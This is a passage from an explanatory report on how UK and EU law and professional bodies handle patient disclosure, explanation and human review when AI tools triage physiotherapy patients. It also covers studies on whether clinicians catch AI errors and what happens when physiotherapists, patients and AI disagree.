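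AI use is also likely to be material when the software replaces a person. Someone choosing an app that delivers the whole course of treatment would probably think it significant that a physiotherapist could treat them instead. Because the test covers what matters to the particular patient, a physiotherapist who knows that a patient distrusts AI should mention that AI is being used, even if most patients wouldn't care.

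In the worked example, the most important omission was the clinical warning that the woman risked permanent incontinence by staying at home with her symptoms and should go to hospital. Even a thorough notice about AI would not have told her that, though she might have decided to phone if she had known that only software had read her answers. To win compensation for not being told about the AI, she would have to prove that she would otherwise have acted differently and avoided the injury.

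### What professional bodies expect

The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy probably asks for more than the law requires. Its first principle is that patients should be able to tell when a service uses AI, what the AI does and how it may influence decisions. Under principle 17, patients should also give informed consent before AI tools are used in their care, particularly if their data will contribute to AI models. The Society doesn't want this consent "hidden in fine print".

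A sensible reading of the consent principle is that trivial uses need a general notice at most, while the physiotherapist should properly discuss with the patient any tool that affects or records their care. Taken literally, the principle would also cover a tool that corrects the grammar of an appointment letter, and asking for consent to every such tool would soon lead patients to agree without reading.

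The Society's two principles on choice differ slightly. Principle 18 says patients should be able to decline AI-supported services "where possible", without losing access to care. Principle 11 says patients should be able to receive care without AI, and doesn't add "where possible". Both are difficult to meet for a service that has built its referrals around an AI form. The service can offer a telephone number, but declining AI still affects access if callers wait three weeks and patients who use the form get a reply in a minute.

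Australian guidance says "must" where British guidance says "should", but the difference is smaller than the wording suggests. The Australian Physiotherapy Association says clinicians "must disclose whether AI is assisting in patient care", explain the tool's nature, purpose and limitations, obtain consent without coercion and document it. However, Ahpra's guidance takes precedence, and it lets the amount of detail depend on how the practitioner uses AI.

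California's rule is narrower. Since 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. That exemption makes sense if the professional actually reads the message.

For the back-pain form, three sentences above the first question would tell patients most of what they need to know: "Software will read your answers first and suggest how soon you need care. A physiotherapist will then read them and decide. If you would rather speak to a person, call this number." The service should publish the second sentence only if it is true. It would be false if the physiotherapist saw only a name and a rating.

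### UK rights when software decides alone

Data protection law gives patients more specific rights, but the strongest ones apply only when software makes an important decision by itself. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on such decisions by inserting Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR, the UK's general data protection law. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

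The new rules cover decisions that are both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), includes effects on health, such as access to medical treatment. A rating that decides whether someone goes to hospital or stays at home would almost certainly count as significant.

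A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, except to require people to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts. For now, the most detailed account is the ICO's. It expects the reviewer to:

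- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in a decision.

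Simple rules may fall outside these provisions. The ICO does not treat a system as making its own decision when it only applies a rule that a person has set. If the form sends everyone who ticks "new difficulty passing urine" to an emergency message, the clinicians who wrote the rule have arguably made the decision. An AI tool that assesses a free-text account, however, makes its own evaluation.

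If a decision is both significant and solely automated, the provider must supply four safeguards: it must give the patient information about the decision and let her make representations (put her side and add anything the system missed), obtain human intervention, and contest the result. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the information must concern her own case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. When the provider gives her the decision, it should also tell her how to challenge it.

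Human intervention happens after a decision, whereas human involvement is part of making it. The person who intervenes must be able to change the result, and should look at the original data as well as anything the patient adds. The provider must act on a request without undue delay and within a month, or three months if the request is complex. That might be fast enough when a patient has been refused a course of physiotherapy, but it is too slow in an emergency such as suspected cauda equina syndrome, so providers also need a much faster clinical route.

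### The extra rule for health data

The 2025 Act relaxed restrictions on automated decisions, but much less for healthcare than for other sectors. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would keep the previous right to human involvement only where a decision used "special category" data. Health information falls in that category, so a physiotherapy service still needs special permission to let software make decisions alone.

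The patient's explicit consent can provide that permission if it covers all the personal data behind the decision. If the tool also reads her GP record, she must consent to that as well as to the use of her form. She must have a real choice and be able to withdraw her consent later. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says the request should be separate from any others, so it should not be included in the terms and conditions.

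Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the patient, or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. An NHS trust might argue that its general powers to provide care authorise automated triage. Under the ICO's draft, the law need not mention automation by name, but the trust would have to show that automation was a reasonable and proportionate way to do the job. The ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* adds that many of the public interest conditions apply only if there is a good reason for not getting explicit consent.

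Health services normally use patients' data under a condition for health or social care. ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists this condition separately from substantial public interest. The health or social care condition permits a physiotherapist to read a patient's form, but health services could easily miss that it does not by itself permit software to decide alone what happens next.

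The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. Until then, providers should treat the draft as a good indication of the ICO's view, but not as settled law.

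### The patient's rights in the back-pain example

Whether a physiotherapist clicked "approve" matters less than what the physiotherapist could see and do beforehand:

| Right under UK data protection law | Physiotherapist read her answers and could change the rating | Physiotherapist saw only her name and the rating | Nobody approved the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy notice and a copy of her data, including the form and rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
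| Information about the logic of the automated decision and why it was made | No | Probably | Yes |
| Making representations, human intervention and contesting the decision | No | Probably | Yes |
| Protection from an automated decision using health data without explicit consent or another special condition | No | Probably | Yes |

In all three versions, she can complain, and the duty of candour still applies. In the first, she has no specific data protection right to human intervention, because a person has already made the decision. She may find it odd to have fewer rights against a physiotherapist who read her symptoms and missed their importance than against a service where nobody read them. She has to rely on negligence law and HCPC's standards instead.

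Trusts should worry about the middle column, because the rules on automated decisions probably still apply when a physiotherapist approves every rating but has only seconds for each patient and can't see the answers. The trust may also have no lawful basis for letting the software decide. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Physiotherapists who want more time for reviews can therefore tell their manager that the current arrangement may be unlawful as well as unsafe.

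### EU law

Patients in Ireland still have the older version of these rights, under the EU's GDPR. It generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions, and has its own extra restriction for health data.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets "solely automated" broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in the SCHUFA case (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract. By analogy, a triage rating might count as the decision even if a physiotherapist later approves it. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in a clinical setting. Such rulings no longer bind UK courts, though judges may consider them.

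In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit standing too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, since a complex formula would not help most people. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Data Protection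 Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) procedure. A triage company therefore could not refuse all explanation by calling its model confidential.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rules, it also covers decisions that a person makes with AI's help, so patients would still have this right even if a physiotherapist had carefully approved the decision. The UK has no equivalent right.

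However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. It does not include tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so Article 86 would not cover many exercise and movement analysis products. A self-referral tool for back pain is a borderline case because most of its patients are not emergencies, but it is partly meant to identify those who are.

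Whether Article 86 applies yet is also open to dispute. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed most duties for high-risk systems, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it appears to be in force. However, the list does include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a clinic could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

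| Provision | What the patient gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Limits on automated decisions, and an explanation on request | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The UK safeguards described above | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that she is dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of AI's role in certain high-risk decisions | 2 August 2026, though possibly with little effect before 2 December 2027 |
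| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a listed high-risk system is helping to make a decision about her | 2 December 2027 |

A patient in Dublin may therefore have a right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision for more than a year before the Act requires anyone to tell her that AI assisted with it.

### What an explanation can contain

A patient who asks "why did you tell me to stay at home?" probably wants the clinical reason, which connects the decision to her symptoms and what they might mean. A physiotherapist can give that reason without knowing anything about the software, provided they assessed her information themselves. If they didn't, they have no clinical reason to give, and making one up to fit the software's rating would be dishonest.

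She may also want to know what information the service used. An account of the data would cover which answers the tool received, whether it looked at her GP record, what rating it produced, and what the physiotherapist then saw. This is often the most useful part of an explanation after a mistake, because it might show that the tool ignored the free-text box, or that it processed the sentence about her bladder and still chose self-management. The ICO recommends systems with an audit trail, and without one the provider may be unable to give this account.

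The provider can learn more by running the form through the tool again with one answer changed. If ticking a box for numbness changes the rating to "emergency", staff can tell the patient that this answer would have made the difference. They need to use the same version of the tool, and if it can rate identical forms differently, they need to repeat the test several times. The test shows only what would have changed the rating, so a clinician still has to judge whether the rating was clinically right.

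A technical account describes the model's type, training data and error rates, and perhaps how much weight the model gave to each part of the input. Some of this is useful to a provider or an investigator. For example, an error rate for patients with cauda equina syndrome would help a trust decide whether to keep using the tool, but it would not explain why the tool got this woman's case wrong.

For many modern models, nobody can fully explain how the model reached a particular answer. A model may contain billions of numbers that have no clinical meaning on their own. Software can highlight the words or parts of an image that seem to have influenced an output, but these highlights are approximations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods highlighted much the same parts of an image even after the researchers replaced the model's learned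 settings with random ones, so those highlights could hardly have explained what the model had learned.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raised a further problem in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A highlighted area shows where a model was looking, but not what it found there. If a triage tool highlighted "can't pee properly" on the woman's form, a reader might assume that it had recognised the danger. It might equally have treated the words as a sign of an ordinary urine infection. The three researchers thought that thorough testing protects patients better than explanations of individual outputs. (Whether explanations help the clinicians who review AI outputs is a separate question, which experiments have tested.)

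The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) warns that overly technical explanations make decisions harder to understand. It asks organisations to describe in plain language what information they used, why it was relevant and how the decision may affect the person. People in the commission's workshops asked for something similar.

### What the physiotherapist could say

If the woman is still at home when the physiotherapist discovers the mistake, the physiotherapist should first call her briefly to say that she needs to go to an emergency department now. The explanation can wait until she is safe. The physiotherapist shouldn't withhold an apology for fear of a claim, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence in England and Wales.

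Suppose the screen showed only her name and the rating. Once she has had her scan, the physiotherapist could say:

> "You told us that you had pain in both legs and new trouble passing urine. Those symptoms can mean that something is pressing on the nerves to your bladder, and we should have sent you to hospital that day. Instead, we told you to look after yourself at home. That was wrong, and I am sorry. A computer program read your form and suggested that advice, and I approved it. My screen showed me your name and the suggestion, but not what you had written, and I should have looked at your form before approving it. I don't know yet why the program got it wrong. We have asked the company that makes it, and our clinical safety lead will ring you by Friday to tell you what we have found, even if we don't have the full answer. We can send you a copy of your form and the rating. You can also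 ask for someone who wasn't involved to review what happened, and I'll give you the name and number of the person to contact."

This account takes about a minute to give. The trust should also send it in writing, and provide an interpreter or an easy-read version if the patient needs one. Before speaking to her, the physiotherapist should check the facts against the logs, and should promise a call by Friday only if someone has agreed to make it. If the screen did show her answers, the second paragraph has to change to say, "I could see what you had written, and I missed how serious it was."

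## Does human review catch AI errors?

Having a physiotherapist read every form protects patients only if the physiotherapist notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice such errors, but mostly with doctors.

Reviewers can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the worked example, that evidence was the woman's own sentence about her bladder. The other mistake is rejecting sound advice, which researchers call under-reliance. For example, a physiotherapist who has seen dozens of false alarms from a triage tool might change a correct emergency rating to a routine appointment.

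Counting how often clinicians agree with a tool doesn't reveal either mistake, because agreement is the right response when the tool is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, makes this objection to simple agreement rates. A better experiment records the clinician's own answer first, then reveals the AI's answer and lets the clinician switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible results when one of the two is right and the other wrong:

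| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Clinician keeps first answer | Clinician switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

In most of the experiments below, reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer, which probably makes errors easier to catch than they would be on a triage list. The physiotherapist in the worked example had no first answer to defend, because the tool's rating was already on the screen.

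### Experiments with physiotherapists

Very few experiments have tested physiotherapists as reviewers of AI, and all have been very small. For *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) recruited six physiotherapists and ten occupational therapists. The therapists watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how far the arm moved and whether the person leaned or twisted to compensate, then saw the AI's score and could change their own.

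The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Seeing the AI's score raised the therapists' accuracy from 84 to 88 when the AI was right and lowered it from 79 to 68 when the AI was wrong.

The same therapists also used a version that let them explore how the AI had performed on similar patients. With this version, wrong AI scores lowered their accuracy from 86 to 79. The loss was smaller and they worked faster, but the comparison is rough because the cases were different and their starting accuracy was higher. With both versions, wrong scores led therapists to partly abandon views they had already formed.

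In *Tests of large language models' medical competence*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five junior rehabilitation therapists in China 200 multiple-choice questions on musculoskeletal rehabilitation. The therapists answered them alone and then, a month later, with help from a chatbot. The researchers warned them that the chatbot could be wrong and told them to check its answers. The therapists' average score rose from 76.9% to 85.8%. On average, each therapist changed 20.8 answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

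The chatbot clearly helped the therapists, but on average they did not improve on its answers, as a service that uses clinicians to check AI would need them to. The chatbot alone scored 91.5%, with 17 wrong answers out of 200. When the therapists had the final say, they averaged about 28 wrong answers, and only one of the five beat the chatbot. They must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. The test used exam questions, which favour software because everything relevant is on the page and there is no patient to examine.

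The best evidence from real clinics comes from interviews, which can't measure how many errors people catch. Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026), in *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, interviewed ten Norwegian physiotherapists who had used SupportPrim PT. This tool finds three earlier patients who resembled the current one and did well, and shows their treatment. Most of the physiotherapists used it to confirm what they already planned to do.

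Physiotherapists caught some of the AI tool's bad suggestions, such as unsuitable activity levels for some people with chronic fatigue syndrome. They sometimes avoided showing patients suggestions they disagreed with.

One physiotherapist who works alone in a remote area was glad to have confirmation that others made the same choices. But the tool draws on what other physiotherapists did, so agreement may only mean that they share a habit.

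None of these studies involved a triage list or a red flag, but research without AI gives some reason for concern about both. In *Assessment of differential diagnostic skills of physiotherapists related to the cervical spine*, physiotherapists received eight written cases of neck complaints. Most chose suitable treatment for the musculoskeletal cases, but significantly fewer made the right decision when the cause was a critical medical condition. Reviewers may therefore be least reliable when a mistake by the tool would do the most harm.

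### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

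Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the planted errors caused the whole gap, they lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on each affected case. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Worryingly, training and free choice, two of the usual remedies, did not prevent the harm.

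*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions, read an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

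The doctors adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. So they could often tell good advice from bad, but they still gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), by contrast, other dermatology professionals kept a correct first answer about 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted correct advice only about 10% of the time. They were hard to mislead mainly because they rarely changed their minds. Even so, incorrect advice lowered their accuracy on the affected cases from 51% to 44%.

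This stubbornness may be common among experts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported in August 2026 that roughly three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate. The effect is strongest in highly trained people. The two dermatology groups accepted good advice at very different rates, 64% and 10%, so neither figure is a safe estimate for physiotherapists.

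### Do explanations help reviewers?

Showing clinicians the reasons behind AI advice may not stop wrong advice from misleading them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a randomised experiment using written patient cases. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

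Later research adds detail but is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. It rose to 88.5% when the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction were also highlighted, but the extra 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

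Cited sources are more persuasive than other kinds of explanation, and possibly more dangerous. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors who thought at least one source supported the AI switched to its answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% for those who thought none did.

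When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought a source supported the AI's answer kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. A physiotherapist who sees a real guideline cited beside a recommendation should still check whether the guideline applies to this patient.

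One type of explanation did reduce over-reliance, but it had a drawback. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew report an earlier version of the stroke experiment, with seven therapists, two of them physiotherapists, and ten people with no clinical training. The basic display showed the three measurements that had most influenced the AI's score. The other display added "what-if" explanations of how the measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score. The researchers hoped these would make people think harder about whether the score was right.

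The AI was wrong in five of every eight cases. Its wrong scores lowered the therapists' accuracy by 8.6 points with the basic explanations and by 2.8 points with the what-if explanations. Out of 56 decisions with each version, the what-if explanations led therapists to reject 11 more wrong scores, but also six more right ones. So part of the benefit seems to have come from therapists distrusting the AI in general. That helps when most of a tool's outputs are wrong, but it would be harmful with a tool that is nearly always right.

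Overall, participants rated the basic version as more useful and more trustworthy, even though it misled them more. A provider that chooses a screen design by asking staff which they prefer could easily pick the worse one.

### Time pressure and rare errors

Therapists also took longer with the what-if explanations, averaging 70 seconds per assessment compared with 49 seconds without them. Both averages exceed the 22 seconds per rating that the physiotherapist with the triage list may have.

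There is little direct evidence on how speed affects reviewers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes close to providing it. In that study, 35 clinicians worked through 12 simulated emergencies with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. But the researchers varied the type of AI support and not the time available, so the results can't show the effect of hurrying. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study were still misled by flawed advice with an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, so physiotherapists would probably not do better in 22 seconds.

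Experiments also make errors far more common than they should be with a good tool in practice. Researchers plant errors in half the cases because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to learn anything. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about one in 44.

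People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool such as a hammer. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a patient's account is a different task, but a physiotherapist who has approved 500 correct ratings in a row has also learned to expect no errors. If the same effect applies, reviewers in an ordinary clinic may catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers in these trials.

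### Losing the skill to review

Long use of AI could also weaken the skill that review depends on. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at several centres in Poland did without AI, some before the centres began using the software routinely and some after.

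The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before exposure to AI and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. It also reported that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

This study was observational, so another change at the same time could explain part of the drop. Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". The question is open even for colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find.

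There seems to be no comparable evidence for physiotherapists. The risk is probably greatest for those who only approve a tool's ratings. Someone who triaged by hand for ten years could lose that skill, but may keep it by assessing patients in clinic. A new graduate who starts with the AI list may never learn to recognise a worrying form that hasn't already been rated.

### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

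Clinicians often make better decisions with AI than without it. Accuracy rose in the studies by Chanda and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. In the lung trial, pathologists corrected a wrong unassisted diagnosis in 477 of the 5,264 readings (9.1%).

*AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials with doctors and chatbots. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, also by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and in both cases did better than doctors using conventional resources such as reference works.

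Adding a doctor to the AI has been less successful. Doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either the second or the third trial. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, came to the same conclusion about doctor-AI teams in general.

Chanda and colleagues' data suggest something similar. The AI was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which they report its accuracy, while doctors who had read its answers were right on 82.6% of all their questions.

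These experiments do not show that a triage tool would be safer without a physiotherapist. They used written cases, which contain all the facts that somebody considered relevant, whereas a patient filling in a form may leave out the most important one. A physiotherapist can phone the patient and ask about numbness, but none of the experiments tested this. A reviewer loses most of this advantage by reading only what the software has already processed, and all of it by seeing only the rating.

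### The arithmetic of review

Human review can catch many errors and still increase the total. In an invented example, a triage tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A physiotherapist reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50, but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct recommendations. After review, there are 58 errors instead of 50.

That leaves 20 errors that the physiotherapist missed and 38 new ones, a total of 58. Without review there would have been 50.

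If the tool makes E errors, and the reviewer corrects C of them but overturns W correct recommendations, the number of errors after review is E − C + W. Review reduces the number of errors only if C is larger than W.

The tool's error rate has a large effect on whether that happens. This reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 4% of right ones. Suppose p is the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

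0.60 × p > 0.04 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 6.25%. With a less accurate tool, the same physiotherapist would do more good than harm. With a better tool, the same physiotherapist does more harm than good, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct recommendations to spoil.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which is wrong for triage. Suppose each of the tool's original errors is a missed emergency, each wrongful overturn is a needless hospital referral, and a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless referral. If a needless referral counts as one unit of harm, the tool's 50 errors add up to 500 units without review. With review, the 20 remaining missed emergencies add up to 200 units and the 38 needless referrals to 38, for a total of 238. Review therefore cuts the harm by more than half, even though it increases the number of errors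 from 50 to 58.

The break-even condition with costs is that ten times C must be larger than W. The table applies both tests to the same reviewer at different error rates, rounded to whole numbers:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Corrected | Wrongly overturned | Errors after review | Cost before review | Cost after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 | 100 | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 | 500 | 238 |
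| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 | 1,000 | 436 |

With a very accurate tool (first row), review saves only 20 units, before counting the reviewer's time. At two minutes per recommendation, that time comes to more than 33 hours. A service might do more good by spending those hours phoning patients whose forms mention leg or bladder symptoms.

The result also depends on the direction of the physiotherapist's mistakes. If some of the 38 wrongful overturns had cancelled a correct emergency rating, each of those would have counted as ten units instead of one. If 30 of the 38 were of that kind, the review in the second row would have no benefit. The factor of ten is also invented. Permanent incontinence is surely more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary evening in an emergency department, but needless referrals also delay other people's scans, and the delays get worse as the referrals accumulate.

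In a real service, E, C and W are unknown, but the provider can estimate them by having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of forms without seeing the tool's rating or the reviewer's decision. If the provider audited only the cases where the physiotherapist disagreed with the tool, it would learn C and W but miss the errors the physiotherapist left uncorrected, so it would not know what share of the tool's errors the review catches.

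### When review improves decisions

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. The reviewer might have examined the patient or be able to phone them. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the patient's own words and enough knowledge of serious disease to recognise what they mean.

It probably also helps to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited by Lee and Chew, found that slowing people down and making them decide first can reduce over-reliance. But the therapists in both stroke experiments decided first, and wrong scores still swayed them. Deciding first also takes longer, so a provider may have to reserve it for forms that mention a possible red flag. Everett and colleagues found benefits in their trial whether the AI's opinion came first or second, so the order may matter less when the AI is good.

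Review is most useful when the tool makes many mistakes or when its mistakes have serious consequences. For low-risk decisions by an accurate tool, such as which of two shoulder stretches to try first, checking every output may achieve nothing. Data protection law may still require meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, even if this does not improve accuracy. Reviewers also need regular practice at assessing patients without the tool, and feedback on both kinds of mistake.

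A rule that holds the reviewer accountable provides none of these things. It may make careless reviewers more careful, but the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had AI training and more than 12 minutes per case, and there is no sign they were careless.

The rule also encourages needless referrals, because a physiotherapist who expects blame for missing an emergency, but not for referring someone needlessly, will send more patients to hospital. Patients would want this up to a point. In the invented example, the physiotherapist could send 299 people needlessly for the sake of the 30 corrections before the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, but no emergency department would accept this for long.

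A fairer rule would hold physiotherapists accountable for reviewing with reasonable care, and providers accountable for showing that the review works. Even the reviewer in the example, who catches 60% of errors, misses 20 emergencies in every 1,000 recommendations. Some of those misses may be careless, but others will be mistakes that most competent colleagues would also have made with the same screen and the same amount of time. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how often other physiotherapists catch the same error under those conditions. The provider should have measured this before relying on the review.

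## What should happen when the physiotherapist, the patient and the AI disagree?

If physiotherapists can see patients' own words and have time to read them, they will sometimes disagree with the tool. Patients and managers will disagree with both. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's principle on human review does not specify who makes the final decision. No UK regulator appears to have published a procedure for such disagreements, so the advice below is based mostly on existing duties and the consequences of each possible mistake.

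### Why the cost of a mistake should set the default

Suppose that missing an emergency is ten times as harmful as sending someone to hospital needlessly, as in the invented example of a triage service above. If p is the chance that a patient has the emergency, sending her does less harm than keeping her at home when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. A physiotherapist who is 90% sure that a patient is fine should therefore still send her. If a missed emergency is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%.

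If the physiotherapist, the patient or the AI tool flags a possible emergency, the case should go to someone who can rule it out that day, even if the other two don't suspect one. This recommendation comes from weighing the consequences, not from an official rule about AI. The closest official equivalent is Martha's Rule, which lets hospital inpatients in England and their families ask a different team for an urgent review if they think the patient is getting worse, without having to persuade the first team.

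Hospitals could not cope if every patient the AI flagged went straight for a scan. If a tool flags 200 patients out of 1,000 and only two of them have cauda equina syndrome, a flagged patient has a 1% chance of having it. A phone call costs far less than a scan, so the physiotherapist can call first and ask about bladder problems, numbness and symptoms in both legs. After the calls, most of the 200 should not need a scan, and the risk for the others should be well above the threshold for one.

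Most disagreements are about smaller matters. If a tool and a physiotherapist recommend different shoulder exercises, the patient can try one set and switch after two weeks, and nobody needs to escalate the disagreement.

### The physiotherapist rejects the tool's advice

In another hypothetical case, a tool predicts that a man will have recovered by six weeks after a knee replacement and recommends discharging him. The physiotherapist finds that his knee bends to only 70 degrees and that he struggles on stairs. The physiotherapist decides what treatment to offer, and the man decides whether to accept it.

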